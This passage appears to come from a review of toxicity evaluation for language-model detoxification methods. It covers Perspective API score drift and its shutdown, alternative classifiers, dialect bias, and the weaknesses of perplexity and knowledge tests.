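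Many of the changes corrected mistakes. The score for a prompt about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the harmless fragment "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic, and those with the largest increases mostly contained swear words inside longer or misspelled words. The newer scores are therefore probably more accurate, and the older ones a less reliable record of how toxic the models were.

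The update affected toxicity probability more than expected maximum toxicity, because a small change in score can move a text across the 0.5 threshold. When Deng and Raffel rescored the original DExperts texts, expected maximum toxicity fell by 36% and toxicity probability fell by 84%.

Most papers also use the 2020 labels to separate toxic prompts from non-toxic ones. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look safer than they are. Measured toxicity fell when they rescored only the continuations, but rose again when they also rescored the prompts, especially for toxic prompts. About 10,000 prompts labeled toxic in 2020 no longer count as toxic, so keeping them in the toxic set lowers its average toxicity score.

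Updates can also change which method looks best. UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.332 at publication and 0.236 when rescored a few months later. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the change. After rescoring, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods than it had at publication, while further training on non-toxic text looked better. The other methods kept nearly the same relative positions, so rescoring all methods together can correct much of the error.

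Rankings of whole models are more fragile. HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time, scored 37 models on different dates in its first six months. Rescoring their output changed the share of toxic texts for 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share of toxic texts fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Such large jumps from small changes show that many of the models were too close together to rank.

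### Copied figures and different settings

Some figures that look comparable come from different classifiers. *PG-CE* (2025) lists toxicity probabilities for GPT-2 of 38.2% on non-toxic prompts and 84.2% on toxic ones, and for DExperts of 10.0% and 42.2%. All four match figures that Leong and colleagues published in their paper on toxification reversal, where they used their own classifier instead of Perspective.

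The ranking of two methods can also depend on the test. In the figures *PG-CE* lists, DExperts does better than GeDi on non-toxic prompts (10.0% against 24.8%) but worse on toxic ones (42.2% against 34.2%). This reversal could be real, because DExperts chooses only among tokens in the main model's nucleus, which may contain few harmless words after a toxic prompt. *RSA-Control* (2024) also reports a better score for GeDi (8.2%) than for DExperts (9.8%), the reverse of their order in 2021.

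Sampling settings also matter. Deng and Raffel measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.148 for RAD at a strength of 100 when sampling from the 20 most probable tokens. Ko and colleagues used nucleus sampling and found 0.184 at the same strength, even though their unmodified GPT-2 scored lower than Deng and Raffel's. HELM samples five continuations per prompt instead of 25 and uses Perspective's score for the first passage the service picks out, not for the whole text.

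The software also affects the scores. *Goodtriever* (2023) reports an expected maximum toxicity of 0.19 for DExperts with the original code and 0.21 with a new implementation that runs more than five times as fast. The 0.21 in the table above probably comes from the new implementation, since Singh and colleagues took their baselines from earlier work by the same group.

Small samples add random error. Liu and colleagues ran PPLM on only 1,000 prompts, and at a toxicity probability near 0.5, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points. The 0.2-point difference they found between PPLM and plain GPT-2 is well within that margin.

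The choice of prompts has the largest effect of all. In one paper, with one scorer, Ko and colleagues measured four toxic rates for the same unmodified Llama-2-7B:

| Prompts | Toxic rate |
|---|---|
| BOLD, openings for open-ended text about people and groups | 0.03 |
| *RealToxicityPrompts*, non-toxic | 0.19 |
| AttaQ, questions meant to provoke harmful answers | 0.38 |
| *RealToxicityPrompts*, challenging | 0.97 |

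Saying that a model is toxic "19% of the time" therefore means little without the prompts, the number of samples and the date of scoring.

### The end of Perspective API

Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their generated texts along with the date they were scored, and to rescore earlier methods' texts before comparing results. Researchers will not be able to rescore texts with Perspective after 31 December 2026, when Jigsaw is closing the service. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool.

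Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw manager said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it for both purposes.

The closure makes benchmarks that depend on Perspective impossible to reproduce, because nobody can check an old score or score a new text on the same scale. To limit the loss, Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Researchers can use it to measure how closely a new classifier agrees with Perspective, but not to score the output of a new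 detoxification method.

None of the available replacements solves every problem:

- **Detoxify** has open weights, so a researcher can keep using one version. Its training data come from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, so it has much the same idea of toxicity as Perspective. Its own documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free and has 13 fixed categories. Its name for the latest model stays the same when the model behind it changes, which could cause the same drift again.
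- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** are open language models that receive the definition of harm in a prompt. They can fit a definition to the task, but two papers can use the same model with different prompts and get different results.

Several recent detoxification studies, including those on ARGRE and GLOSS, already use Detoxify. Other researchers can repeat that scoring after Perspective closes, but the scores won't be comparable with Perspective's. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with a stated version. The safest way to compare a new method with an old one is to run both, or obtain both sets of texts, and score them together.

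### Do people agree with the scores?

A stable scorer could still measure the wrong thing, so some researchers have compared automatic scores with human judgement. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested three remedies on a model with 1.4 billion parameters: removing toxic documents from its training data, resampling up to four times until a separate classifier accepted the text, and applying PPLM. Resampling alone cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.05, and all three together cut it to 0.01.

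Forty-nine annotators then judged 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three ratings per text. They saw the prompt and said whether the continuation added to its toxicity. On average, human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the remedies reduced toxicity as people perceive it. But after strong detoxification, annotators often disagreed with the remaining high automatic scores.

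The rarity of toxic text may explain part of this disagreement. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's scores assume a set of texts in which half are toxic. If $s$ is the score and $\pi$ the true share of toxic texts, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid s) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

If 30% of a model's texts are toxic, a text with a score of 0.8 has a 63% chance of being toxic. If detoxification has reduced the share to 2%, the chance is only 8%. The calculation assumes that a score would equal the chance of toxicity if half the texts were toxic, and that detoxification changes only how common toxic text is. Still, it suggests that most high scores from a well-detoxified model could be false alarms. A method that lowers toxicity probability from 0.02 to 0.01 may mainly be reducing false alarms.

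Human raters also disagree with one another at times. For the unmodified model, Welbl and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means chance. This is partly because 20 tokens often provide too little context for a judgement. Cutting a text after a fixed number of tokens can also split a word and leave "ass" at the end, which the classifier may flag. Human ratings and automatic scores tended to agree more on longer continuations that ended on complete sentences.

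Many methods also learn from the same source as the scorer. Some developers filtered training data with Perspective and then evaluated the resulting models with it, so they could not detect the filter's mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained DExperts on comments labeled by people, although Hartmann and colleagues wrongly list it among the methods trained on Perspective's scores. Its connection to Perspective is less direct, through Jigsaw, which published those comments and labels. SASA and RAD also learned from comments that Jigsaw released. All three methods can therefore learn the same biases from Jigsaw's annotators that Perspective did, such as marking a dialect as rude, and score well because of them.

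### Toxicity that depends on context

Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. According to the research that Hartmann and colleagues review, it flags texts that quote hateful remarks to oppose them, and it regularly misses hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognise. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 score above 0.33 against human labels for incivility. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that the classifier finds, and 1 is perfect.) Incivility is not quite the same as toxicity, but many researchers have used Perspective's score to measure it.

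Detoxification tests usually score the continuation without the prompt, so a reply that endorses an insult or completes a threat can look harmless. Methods built on lists of offensive words, such as GLOSS, tend to miss the same toxicity as the scorer. Low scores for these methods are good evidence that they reduce swearing and open insults, but weak evidence that they reduce politely worded contempt.

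The definition of toxicity is uncertain. Jigsaw's public definition requires text to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions to annotators require only one of the two. Hartmann and colleagues also cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts made people spend less time on social media, so toxic text doesn't always drive readers away.

### Dialects, identities and languages

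Detoxification can lower a model's toxicity score while making the model worse at predicting harmless text about particular groups of people. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 Medium with four methods and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in the comparison dialect, which they call White-aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

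They also used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in White-aligned and African-American English. The unmodified model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American versions. Increasing GeDi's strength to an extreme setting raised that ratio to almost 400. The gap widened with strength for every method they tested this way.

Crowdworkers also noticed the difference in generated text when they compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-tweets with the unmodified model's. They rated the detoxified models' continuations worse in topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African-American English, and the models tended to change the subject. They judged GeDi's continuation more relevant only half as often for these prompts as for White-aligned ones.

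Xu and colleagues trace the effect to the training labels. Annotators who don't know a dialect can mistake it for rudeness, and hostile comments often name minority groups, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the general rise in perplexity comes from training on comments and testing on tweets. Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger model, another training set and Wikipedia's topic data in place of keywords.

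A controlled experiment by Singh and colleagues supports the explanation. They trained a classifier to tell positive tweets from negative ones and varied the share of positive tweets written in African-American English. The accuracy gap between dialects grew as the dialect was split more unevenly between the two labels. When they shifted the hidden states of one dialect toward those of the other, the gap no longer depended on this imbalance, though overall accuracy was only 63.5% with very uneven data. The experiment tested a classifier, so it doesn't show that the same correction would work during generation.

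Newer evidence is mixed. Words such as "black" and "white" were common in the prompts that Perspective stopped flagging between 2020 and 2023, which suggests that Jigsaw had corrected some of Perspective's bias. Ko and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B produced toxic text for 6.6% of prompts about actresses and 3.1% of those about actors, and that both RAD and SASA removed the difference. This is a benefit, but they did not measure whether the model still wrote equally well about both groups. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues still list African-American English, LGBTQ+ content and reclaimed slurs among the texts that Perspective flags too often.

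The errors are larger across languages. Perspective covers 18 languages and Detoxify only seven. Studies cited in the same review found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. With such a scorer, a Hindi model could appear almost free of toxicity without any detoxification. Since *RealToxicityPrompts* and most other test sets are in English, the published scores are weak evidence of how well the methods work in other languages.

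### Long texts and chat models

The standard test uses 20-token continuations, and Perspective may not score much longer ones in full. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 100 tokens of English, a limit that its documentation doesn't mention. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* reports a test of 1,000-token continuations. Unless the researchers split these texts before scoring them, about nine-tenths of each one had no effect on its score. The limit would also explain why GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was no higher over 1,000 tokens than in the short test.

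Most results also come from models that few people use today. GPT-2, released in 2019, is still the usual basis for comparison. Outside researchers can't test methods that edit hidden states or weights on commercial chat models, because the developers don't give them the necessary access. SASA's test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is one of the few on an instruction-tuned open model.

That model's toxic rate of 89% on the challenging prompts, before detoxification, doesn't mean that users often see toxic text. The test has the model continue an unfinished sentence, whereas a chat user normally asks a question and gets an answer. Detoxify flagged only 1.6% of the assistants' turns in the publicly shared conversations that Yan and colleagues collected.

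*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* also tests Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct in a setting closer to ordinary use, by having it describe images from a collection of hateful memes. The paper's method, LTLA, lowered maximum toxicity from 0.249 to 0.188, while an instruction to avoid toxic language lowered it to 0.224. When a model's toxicity starts this low, any method has less to remove, and the scorer's false alarms make up a larger share of the remaining score. Large reductions on GPT-2 are therefore a poor predictor of the benefit to a current assistant.

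### What perplexity and knowledge tests miss

Papers usually report perplexity to show that detoxification hasn't ruined the text, but these figures vary between papers even more than the toxicity scores do. Ko and colleagues give unmodified GPT-2 Large a perplexity of 6.6, while Singh and colleagues give it 24.7, although both used GPT-2 XL as the judge. Ko and colleagues' table compares that 6.6 with a DExperts figure copied from 2021, so DExperts seems to multiply perplexity by five instead of raising it by 27%.

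*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* warns that some methods reach a low perplexity by repeating a narrow range of safe phrases. For example, the paper gives a DPO-trained GPT-2 a perplexity of 21.6, below the unmodified model's 25.6, but the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.87 to 0.76. Figures copied from other papers can also make a method wrongly appear to lower perplexity. The paper lists Quark, a reinforcement-learning method, at only 12.5. The same figure appears among those that Ko and colleagues took from Deng and Raffel, whose unmodified GPT-2 scored 11.3, so Quark had probably raised perplexity slightly.

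Average perplexity can also hide serious damage to a model's performance on a small part of the language. Suppose perplexity rises by a factor of 4.3 on texts that make up 1% of a test set and stays the same on the rest. Overall perplexity then rises by only 1.5%, because $4.3^{0.01} \approx 1.015$. Gehman and colleagues concluded from small changes in average perplexity that detoxification hadn't weakened their models, but such small changes don't rule out the kind of loss that Xu and colleagues found a year later.

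Perplexity is also a poor test of whether the text still does what the prompt called for. In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, a man is insulting someone and the prompt ends at "you have no". With SASA, the model completes the sentence with "idea" and a remark about what it's like to live with an eating disorder. The continuation is fluent and free of insults, but it has little to do with the quarrel.

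General-knowledge tests are mostly multiple choice, so they can miss even the incoherent writing that Goyal and colleagues' steering caused in GPT-2. They also contain little dialect and few questions about insults or minority groups, the subjects that detoxification is most likely to affect. Xu and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Such a restriction would barely change a model's score on a test of school subjects. To detect it, researchers would have to ask the model about the avoided subject before and after detoxification and have people who know the subject judge the answers.
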